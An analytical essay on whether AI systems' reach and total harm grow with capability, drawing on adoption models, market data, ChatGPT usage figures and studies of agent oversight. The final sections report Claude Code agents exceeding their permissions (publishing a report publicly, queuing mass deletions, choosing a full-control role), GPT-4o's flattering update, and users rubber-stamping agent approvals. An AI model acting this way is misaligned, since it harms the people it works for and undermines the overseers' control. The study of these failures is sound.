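# Does an AI System's Reach Grow with Its Capability? Adoption, Distribution and the Size of Harm from AI Failures

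## The argument that weak AI can do only limited harm, and where reach enters it

ChatGPT and similar AI systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Developers release these models in generations, each usually more capable than the last. Capability here means how well a system performs across tasks, which developers usually measure with standard tests called benchmarks. Every generation so far has sometimes failed, by giving wrong answers or bad advice or by taking actions nobody asked for. The total harm from these failures depends on both the system's capability and its reach, meaning how many people it affects and how often.

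One argument in AI safety is that a weak system's failures do limited harm, so developers and governments can safely learn from them before stronger systems arrive. An objection is that a weak system with a billion users can do a great deal of harm in total. The reply is that reach grows with capability because people adopt what is useful, so a weak system will rarely get a billion users, and total harm still grows with capability.

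### Learning while failures are small

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows a policy of "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and revises its safeguards for the next one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to release less powerful versions first, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right" and to let society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".

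In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI came in one sudden jump, weak systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with far more caution than their apparent power seems to warrant. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The company also states the premise that the more powerful an AI is, the bigger the potential consequences when it acts against human intentions.

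The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first withheld for fear of malicious use. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher then at Google, went to a dinner that OpenAI hosted on the model's implications to argue that this caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) judged that GPT-2 "caused exactly zero damage to anyone", but he thinks he was right for the wrong reason. In his view, GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had the better case.

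The GPT-2 example has limits. OpenAI now describes its handling of the model as the outsized caution suited to a world where AI advances in sudden jumps, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history (Fortune, 2025). GPT-2 also had a tiny audience compared with later chatbots, so its record cannot show whether weakness or small reach kept it harmless.

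There is better evidence that early deployment teaches something. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and after two years it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The strongest doubt comes from John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), which argues that trial and error fixes only the problems people can see, and that training a model on human approval tends to hide the rest. Richard Ngo replied that iteration can help by degrees rather than simply working or failing. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since added weight to the doubt, reporting in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training results become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable and that a key method of monitoring them is weakening.

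### Small harms, many uses

Even if each failure of a weak system is small and visible, the total harm can still be large. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that making individual failures rare does not solve the problem in practice.

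This expected number is the same whether or not the failures are independent, but dependent failures can occur in clusters. Millions of people may use the same model, so one flaw can give many of them the same wrong answer on the same day.

Carlini worries about this kind of harm. He expects companies to put AI into jobs it cannot do well, because it is cheap and never tires, and he points to models that already screen tenants and job applicants. He doubts that a single such failure will cost billions of dollars, but he finds it entirely plausible that a billion dollars of harm could be spread over a few hundred million people, at a few dollars each. Few of them would have reason to complain, and some would never know. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) extends the argument to harms that have no dollar value, claiming that a 1% bias toward telling users what they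 want to hear, repeated over billions of daily uses, would reduce a society's supply of accurate information. No measurements support this claim yet, but it is hard to dispute that a small bias adds up when it is repeated that often.

### Why reach may follow capability

In an open market, an AI system's reach depends on people choosing to use it, which the objection overlooks. A chatbot that fails at most tasks gives people little reason to return, and a business that tries it on real work will probably drop it. If adoption works this way, early systems do little harm per failure and also have few users.

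Capability is at most one cause of adoption. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical leadership will matter little if people and institutions do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. Some AI features also reach people who did not seek them out, through a distribution channel, which is an existing product such as a search engine or an operating system. AI Overviews, the AI answers that Google places in its search results, got their audience this way.

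Such cases require a distinction between exposure and reliance. People are exposed to a system's output when it is shown to them, and they rely on the system when they act on its output, or let it act for them, without checking. Someone who scrolls past an AI answer about drug doses has only been exposed to it, while someone who takes the suggested dose without checking has relied on it. A feature can gain a billion exposures overnight but far less reliance, so audience size alone is a poor guide to harm.

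User counts can also understate reach. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that take actions for a user), finds that the person harmed often had no contact with the agent. When a landlord uses a screening model that wrongly rejects a tenant, the landlord is the user, but reach has to include the tenant.

### Total harm as a product

These considerations fit into one formula. Total harm over some period, say a month, is

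$$H = N \times u \times f \times c \times s$$

N is the number of people reached, and u is the average number of uses per person. A use that affects a bystander counts as one of the bystander's uses. The failure rate, f, is the share of uses in which the system gives a wrong or harmful result. The uncaught share, c, is the fraction of those failures that nobody notices or corrects before they do harm. Severity, s, is the average harm done by one uncaught failure.

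The last three factors have a close precedent. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write the expected loss per decision as the product of the probability of failure, the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the expected severity of that harm. Multiplying this loss by the number of uses gives the total expected loss. Their derivation assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, though they note that this may not hold, for instance if companies test highly automated systems more rigorously.

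The five factors do not have to be independent for their product to equal total harm. If each factor is an average over the right group (failures per use, uncaught failures per failure, harm per uncaught failure), the terms cancel and leave total harm, provided that caught failures cause no harm. Independence matters when the product is used for prediction. For example, someone who halves the failure rate and expects harm to halve is assuming that people will go on checking as carefully as before.

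Most safety tests measure only f, and on an artificial mix of prompts. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. When the researchers weighted these scores by how often each subject comes up in real conversations, they estimated that hateful or toxic output was roughly six times as frequent as self-harm content.

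### Comparing one generation with the next

Capability has no natural unit. A model that scores 80 on a benchmark is not twice as capable as one that scores 40, so it makes little sense to ask how much harm a unit of capability adds. One can still compare two successive generations by dividing each factor for the newer model by the same factor for the older one and multiplying the five ratios. The figures below are invented.

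| Factor | Older model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 million | 200 million | 2.0 |
| Uses per person per month | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Share of failures uncaught | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Severity | $1.00 | $1.50 | 1.5 |
| Total harm per month | $50 million | $105 million | 2.1 |

The newer model is twice as reliable, and total harm is 2.1 times as high. Both models fail 100 million times a month, because the doubling of users cancels the halving of the failure rate. The whole increase comes from what happens after a failure: fewer people catch it, and it does more damage. An individual user would hardly notice, since harm per use rises by only 5%. To hold total harm at its old level, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate to just under 0.5%. (Benefits grow with use as well, and the formula leaves them out.)

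A better model can still fail more severely. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that a chatbot that flatters a user about a bad business plan is annoying, whereas a capable agent with the same fault helps carry out the plan. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Severity may rise even for systems with almost no reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

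### Weak and strong recoupling

The objection from mass use breaks the link between harm and capability, because a weak system can do great harm if many people use it. If more capable systems also gain more reach, the link is restored, which is called recoupling. Weak recoupling means that reach rises with capability, and strong recoupling means that total harm does.

Evidence for weak recoupling does not establish strong recoupling. For example, if the number of users doubles while the failure rate falls by three quarters, and nothing else changes, total harm halves. Strong recoupling also does not require reach to grow, since a large enough rise in the severity of failures would produce it with the same number of users.

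*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) contains a formal model in which a similar thing happens. The probability of total failure is

$$F = 1 - (1 - F_0)\,e^{-\mu_0 - \eta x s}$$

where F₀ is the probability of an overt failure, x is the scale of the system and s (in this model only) is how far its rules have been codified. The exponential term is the chance of avoiding failures that pass every formal check; μ₀ sets their baseline and η how fast they grow with scale. Larger scale can make overt failures rarer and still raise total failure, whenever (1 − F₀)ηs is greater than the rate at which F₀ falls. The model shows that visible improvement and growing total failure are compatible. Scale there is not capability, though, and the result cannot tell anyone how often real systems behave this way. Whether total harm has in fact risen with capability is an empirical matter.

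Even strong recoupling would be only a correlation, which doesn't limit the harm a particular weak system can do. In Srivastava and Sah's own example, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on August 1, 2012 with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, before staff could halt the system. The program had almost no general capability and only one firm ran it, but it had direct access to the market and almost nobody checked its orders. The people who deploy a system choose its access and oversight, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* finds that the same model on the same task fails differently depending on such choices.

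### Three comparisons that people confuse

"More capable systems reach more people" can mean at least three things.

The claim that reach grows with capability can mean that later generations of AI systems are more capable than earlier ones and have more users. This could be true even if capability didn't cause the growth in users, because prices, habits and the number of products also change from year to year.

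The claim that reach grows with capability can be about models on sale at the same time, so that the most capable should have the most users. This comparison removes the effect of calendar time, but models can still differ in price and speed. A cheap model of middling ability might well be the most popular, even in a year when every model on sale is more capable and more widely used than its predecessor.

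The claim can also be about products that are distributed differently, such as an AI answer in a search engine and a chatbot that people must seek out. In that case, the weaker system may have a much larger audience.

The case for learning from early failures says that small failures come before large ones, so it depends mostly on the comparison over time. The objection's best examples come from differences in distribution. Both can be right, because average reach may grow with each generation even while a weak feature in a popular product reaches more people than the best model of its day.

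### What recoupling would mean for the optimist

Someone who is optimistic about learning from early failures has reason to welcome recoupling, because it reduces the total harm from those failures as well as the harm from each one. But it also makes later failures more harmful. If total harm were multiplied by 2.1 with each generation, as in the invented case, it would be about nine times as high after three generations. Lessons from the first generation would have to come quickly and still apply to later systems that reach more people, do more damage per failure and are perhaps checked less.

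Small early reach also gives people fewer chances to discover rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million uses, and will appear about a hundred times in a billion. Wentworth's example of leaded gasoline is similar, since a test would have had to run at large scale for decades to reveal the damage. Rare faults in early systems with few users may therefore pass unnoticed into later systems with many.

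## Whether more capable models gain more users

If people adopt what is useful, someone starts to use an AI system when it beats their alternative, which may be another tool or doing the work themselves. They weigh its price and the time they spend learning it and checking its output. Adoption therefore has a threshold. A model can improve and still gain no users if it remains below that threshold, but a small improvement near it can bring in many people at once.

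### How a small improvement can bring many users

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) derives a simple version of this rule for people at home. To a first approximation, a household adopts ChatGPT if it saves more time than it takes to learn and use. Suppose someone spends four hours a month on paperwork, and learning and using a chatbot would take half an hour. If the chatbot would make them 10% more efficient, they would save only 24 minutes, so they don't adopt it. At 15%, they would save 36 minutes, so they do. An easier interface can have the same effect as a better model, because it reduces the time needed to learn and use the chatbot.

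Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, develop a fuller model for office and professional work. A worker has a fixed budget of time and attention, and an AI tool produces tasks in a fixed mix. Every hour that the worker spends instructing the tool and reviewing its output is an hour lost to their own tasks. The worker adopts the tool when

$$\chi \cos\varphi \ge \varrho$$

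Here χ is how much the tool produces per hour of supervision, and ϱ is the value of what the worker produces in an hour of working alone. The cosine, between 0 and 1, measures how well the tool's mix of tasks matches the tasks the worker most needs more of.

In a hypothetical example, a worker alone produces 1 unit of value an hour, and the cosine, which measures how well the tool matches the worker's needs, is 0.6. A version of the tool that produces 1.5 units per supervised hour is worth 0.9 units to this worker (1.5 × 0.6), so the worker doesn't use it. The next version is 13% better and produces 1.7 units, which are worth 1.02, so the worker adopts it. A colleague whose needs match the tool better, with a cosine of 0.8, would have adopted it at 1.25 units.

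The paper calls χ the tool's capability, but χ differs from a benchmark score. A new model that scores higher but needs more checking may leave χ unchanged. A worker who stops checking gets more output per hour of supervision from the same model.

Koren and colleagues also show that the range of tools a worker would accept widens very fast just above the lowest useful level of capability. At 1% above that level, the worker accepts any task mix within about 8 degrees of the ideal one. At 10% above, the limit is about 25 degrees, and a further 1% adds only about one degree. They suggest this could help explain sudden waves of adoption when a technology goes from not quite good enough to just good enough.

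The angle probably exaggerates the effect. In a job with more than three tasks, a narrow cone contains a tiny share of all possible task mixes, so the share the worker accepts grows slowly at first. The model also describes only one worker at a time. A wave of new users would require many people to have similar thresholds, and the paper is theoretical and has no data on whether they do.

In the model, a worker also starts using a tool part of the time before it is good enough to use for everything. Better tools can therefore raise the number of uses per person as well as the number of users. Once a worker has one tool, a second has to beat both the first and unaided work. Each new tool therefore faces a higher bar, and one that would have gained millions of users in 2023 might gain none in 2026.

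### Reported use across occupations

If adoption depends on capability, people should use AI most in jobs where it can do the largest share of the work. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) tested this for the United States in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They scored each occupation by how much of its work AI could do at four stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and agents.

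To build the scores, the researchers split 19,281 job tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at every stage. The models estimated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the subtask without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs something such as physical presence or legal authority. The score is the average of these ratings, out of 100. The average occupation's score rose from about 12 before ChatGPT to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents.

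Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with a survey that asked workers, between August 2025 and May 2026, whether they used generative AI at work. Across 141 occupations, an average of 45% of workers said they did, with a range from 5% to 87%. The increase in an occupation's score from the first stage to the last correlates with reported use at 0.71 and explains 51% of the variance between occupations. The increase from chatbots to reasoning models predicts use better by itself, with a correlation of 0.77 and 60% of the variance explained. How well AI could do a job before ChatGPT explains none of this variance.

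Software developers and housekeeping cleaners fit the pattern. Software developers' score rose 57 points and 79% of them reported using AI, while housekeeping cleaners' score rose 11 points and 11% reported using it. Web developers are an exception, because their score rose almost as much as software developers' but only 43% reported using AI. Another is a group that includes cafeteria attendants and bartenders' helpers, whose score rose the least although 35% reported using AI. Some of these exceptions may be noise, since the survey required only 20 respondents per occupation.

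This is good evidence that use is higher where AI is more capable, but weaker evidence that use rises when AI improves, because it compares different jobs over less than a year and does not follow each job through time. An older measure that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, before reasoning models and agents, has a correlation of 0.73 with the same survey. Both measures may mostly identify jobs that consist of reading and writing on a computer. The scores also account for some obstacles to adoption, which would tend to raise their correlation with actual use. For two of the three questions, the language models answered once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organizational constraints, and the researchers kept the more conservative answer.

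Half of the variance remains unexplained, and employers probably account for some of it. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had invested in remote work, and in the technical staff and coordination that came with it, were more likely to adopt generative AI where it could help them. The study uses job advertisements that mention AI skills as a rough proxy for adoption. Still, its argument fits the threshold model: whether a firm should adopt AI depends on both how productive its existing processes are and what the AI can do.

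### What businesses buy

Surveys of this kind record whether people use AI but not which model they use. The best evidence on model choice comes from the market in which businesses pay to use models. A company's software sends text to a model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), and gets text back. The company pays for each token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.

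*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets to study this market. One comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. The researchers collected OpenRouter's published token counts for each model from its website and the Internet Archive. The other comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and records each firm's use from July 2023 to June 2025. A 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data and repeats the main findings on prices, turnover and differences between uses.

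Neither dataset represents AI use as a whole. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of its recent tokens went to programming. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. Azure has more established firms among its customers, but it offered few models besides OpenAI's in those years. Both datasets leave out people who type into ChatGPT. Token counts also don't measure the number of users, because a programming agent that reads thousands of files uses far more tokens than a person who asks one question.

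Demirer and colleagues measured capability with the Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and other fields and is published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. They could match scores to about half of the models on OpenRouter, but those models handled 87% of the tokens.

In January 2025, half of all tokens went through models that scored 0.30 or higher. By December, that median had risen to 0.44. The best model available in December scored above 0.7, but even the 90th-percentile token went to a model that scored only about 0.6, so frontier models, the most capable at the time, handled a small share of the work.

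The median token's score may have risen largely because scores rose across the whole range of available models. The median new model also scored a little over 0.4 by the end of 2025, so buyers who picked a recent model regardless of its rank would have ended up near the level that Demirer and colleagues observed. Buyers did switch to new models quickly. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens that month, and none of them had existed in February.

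Customers upgraded partly because better models became affordable. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a passage from the journal version in which the economists conclude that firms use lower prices to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI. At its launch price, a frontier model might therefore have gained few of these customers.

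Price alone doesn't determine which models customers use either. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens. The index may miss something that matters to customers, or customers may prefer a familiar brand, better support or stronger privacy. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open models' share stayed consistently below 30%. That conflicts with their results, in which the share rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falls back to 25% by December.

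How much capability customers want varies with the job. In late 2025, the models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization (making web pages rank higher in search results). Existing models are presumably already good enough for many translation customers, so a better model gives them little reason to pay more.

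### Upgrades and new use

People may use a new model for work an older one already did or for work no model did before. Only the second use adds to reach. Demirer and colleagues examined usage on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after several major releases to distinguish the two.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models when it was released in February 2025. As its use rose, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much, and use of other companies' models was hardly affected. Much of the use of Claude 3.7 then moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, though many customers stayed with the older model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also released in February 2025, was fast and cheap but much less capable than the best models. Its use grew without a visible fall in the use of any other model, and total use grew too. The same happened with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming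 model from xAI.

In the harm formula, the Claude releases changed the failure rate and the severity of failures but left the number of uses about the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have increased the number of uses. If this pattern is general, frontier advances mostly give existing users better tools, and reach grows when a good enough model becomes cheap.

A handful of releases on OpenRouter, a small marketplace, can't establish that more capable models gain more users. A large app might have joined OpenRouter in the same week as a release, or moved there from another service, and either would look like new demand. Over a longer period, better models could also attract customers who need months to decide. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider cuts its price for a model by 10%, it sells about 11% more tokens, but much of that increase comes from customers who switch providers.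 They think price cuts don't expand the market much in the short run but may have a larger effect over several years.

### Open-weight models since 2025

Businesses now regularly use cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Many companies keep frontier models for difficult reasoning and send routine work to smaller ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models using downloads and OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten most-used open models. On those lists, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens a month later. Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025. These shares cover only open-model use, so they do not show open models overtaking closed ones.

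Among open models, a lead in capability seems to have come before a lead in adoption. On Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads the following summer. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who use open models pick the best one by default.

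However, their figures show that smaller models get more downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size) account for about 75% of downloads. Larger models are usually more capable, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had as many downloads as all the models from six competing organizations, including OpenAI.

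Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates their counts, while a company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for very large models, accounted for up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter's monthly lists in mid-2025, although it had far fewer downloads than Qwen. Small models are easy to install and test, but that doesn't mean most people who use open models use small ones.

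*Small is Sufficient* (Da Silva Barros, Giroire et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of AI tasks. It finds that many users do not choose the best model available, and points to habit, famous brands and the price of hardware as reasons. In speech recognition, the best model was 14 times the size of an efficient alternative but only 7.8% better. The smaller model had about 605,000 downloads, and the larger one had fewer than 12,000. Even GPT-2 remained popular with developers because it runs on modest computers. Members of the public don't face this hardware limit because they can use the largest models through a website.

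### ChatGPT's growth to 1.2 billion weekly users

ChatGPT is the most important case for the general public. It had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and 900 million by February 2026, and it passed a billion around the end of July. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by early 2026, but competition slowed its growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Growth then sped up, and by September 29 the company was reporting 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

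ChatGPT thus gained about 20 million users a month from February to July and about 100 million a month in August and September. Growth may have slowed again since, because in early December OpenAI still put the number of weekly users at over 1.2 billion. That included more than 100 million who pay, the Chinese technology site DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These figures probably overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself says someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

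A fivefold change of pace within a few months suggests a more sudden cause than the steady improvement of models, perhaps a new feature, a new market or a change in how OpenAI counts. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product. Fry said that people increasingly use ChatGPT to look up places, people, finance and health, for which it searches the web, and that such queries have reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Voice has 250 million weekly users. These figures show what people do with ChatGPT, but not which features attracted new users and which ones existing users happened to try. Web search and voice also make a chatbot more useful without any change in the model's benchmark scores.

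Two earlier episodes are easier to interpret. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was mainly an advance in ease of use. Developers had been renting similar models from OpenAI for months, but ChatGPT put one in a free chat window and gained a million users in five days. In the household model, this cut the time needed to learn and use the tool, and millions of people crossed the threshold even though the AI model was hardly better than before. In March 2025, OpenAI added a much better image generator, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in a single hour. This was a real advance in capability, though in a skill that indexes of reasoning and programming don't measure.

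### Appeal and capability

People may also like a model for reasons that have little to do with how well it performs. About 15% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to role-play, in which the model takes on a character in a story or conversation. The models popular for role-play score considerably lower on the Intelligence Index than those popular for programming. Role-players may care about style, price or whether a model stays in character, none of which the index measures. Being good at role-play could itself count as a capability, but that would make the claim that reach follows capability harder to test, because any popular model must then be capable at something.

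A clearer case is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results were good.

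If people like flattery, a change that makes a model less reliable can increase total harm by raising both the failure rate and the number of uses. About 500 million people already used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update did not have to attract them. The episode does not show that flattery attracts users for long. Complaints spread within days, and nobody knows what would have happened to ChatGPT's audience if OpenAI had left the update in place.

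Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. So many protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Most users moved to GPT-5, but they had little choice, since OpenAI had made it the default model.

### What the evidence supports

Weak recoupling seems to hold across successive generations of AI. Models have become much more capable since 2022, and far more people use them. It is less clear how much of this growth came from greater capability, because prices fell a thousandfold over part of the same period and the products became easier to use. Anyone hoping to learn from early failures needs weak systems to have small audiences, so the cause of the pattern matters less to them than whether it is dependable. The launch of ChatGPT gives reason for doubt, because its model had been available to a small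 number of developers for months before most of its faults reached a mass audience almost overnight.

Among models on sale at the same time, capability is a poor predictor of how many people use a model. It affects usage a good deal in programming but much less in translation, and the typical token on OpenRouter goes to a model much less capable than the best. Many of the failures people meet in daily use therefore come from middling models. These failures may be poor evidence about faults that appear only in the most capable models, which fewer people use.

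The evidence is weakest for products that are distributed differently. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to early 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Some of Gemini's gain probably came from better models. Muppidi notes in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose in late November 2025, just after Google released a new model. Some of the gain also came through Google's own products, including Android phones with Gemini already installed. Market shares alone are not enough to separate the effect of better models from that of wider distribution.

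## Whether more capable systems get more access and less checking

Total harm can grow with capability even if the number of users stays the same. As AI systems improve, companies may give them access to more files, accounts and tools, which raises severity in the harm formula. People may also trust a better system more and check it less, which raises the uncaught share.

### What access adds to a failure

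An agent that can run commands on a company's computers can do damage directly, while a chatbot can only suggest harmful commands. Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases in which an automated check stopped the agent. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes on about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

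Outsiders can't easily measure how much access companies grant AI systems. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured a close proxy, how deeply large American companies have built AI into their business. They used the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, because the law prohibits materially misleading statements in them. They extracted the paragraphs that mention AI or related terms and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, use them to score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5. A score of 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects financial results from it, and a 5 means AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations.

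In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4. The combined share was 21%, up from 5% in 2022. To check the scores, the researchers compared each industry's average with a Census Bureau survey of AI use (a correlation of 0.76) and with business spending on AI products (0.87). These checks support the ranking of industries more than the exact percentages.

The scores are only a rough guide to access, because they cover any machine learning that matters to the business. Meta scores 5 partly because of the systems that rank posts and help advertisers find customers. A company could score 5 without giving a language model access to any customer files.

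It is also unclear how much of the rise came from better models. Yu, Fleming and colleagues make no causal claim, but they say many companies have to wait until general-purpose models are accurate enough for their work, which is a reason to expect a link. But companies in every industry can buy the same models, and in 2025, 70% of software and services companies scored 5, while no bank, insurer or utility did. Current models may suit programming better than banking, but the cost of mistakes and regulators' demands probably explain part of the gap.

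### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more direct evidence on what agents do. The company studied sessions of Claude Code and nearly a million individual actions, such as running a command or sending an email, by agents customers had built on its models. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

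The median length of these stretches was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest stretches grew considerably, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

The longest stretches grew smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks while the product improved. More capable models could still have contributed to the smooth trend, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The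 drop is consistent with capability reducing supervision, but the staff were also gaining experience in those months.

Experience seems to have a large effect on how users supervise an agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn the requests off. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of stretches compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it for 750 sessions.

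Among the customers' agents, a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes wrongly classified actions as involving a person, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

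### Approval as a habit

An approval does little good if the person who gives it hasn't read the request. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to act, having earlier put the figure at 93%. Such high rates are, by themselves, only weak evidence that users aren't reading the requests, because most commands are harmless and a better agent should propose fewer bad ones.

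Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with an AI agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The agent didn't become more capable during a session, so capability can't explain the decline, but habit or fatigue can. The decline may be partly an artifact, if people who click quickly also get through more requests. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

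Many users turn off some or all approval requests. A quarter of sessions started with approvals switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them, especially when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. One recalled becoming more careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

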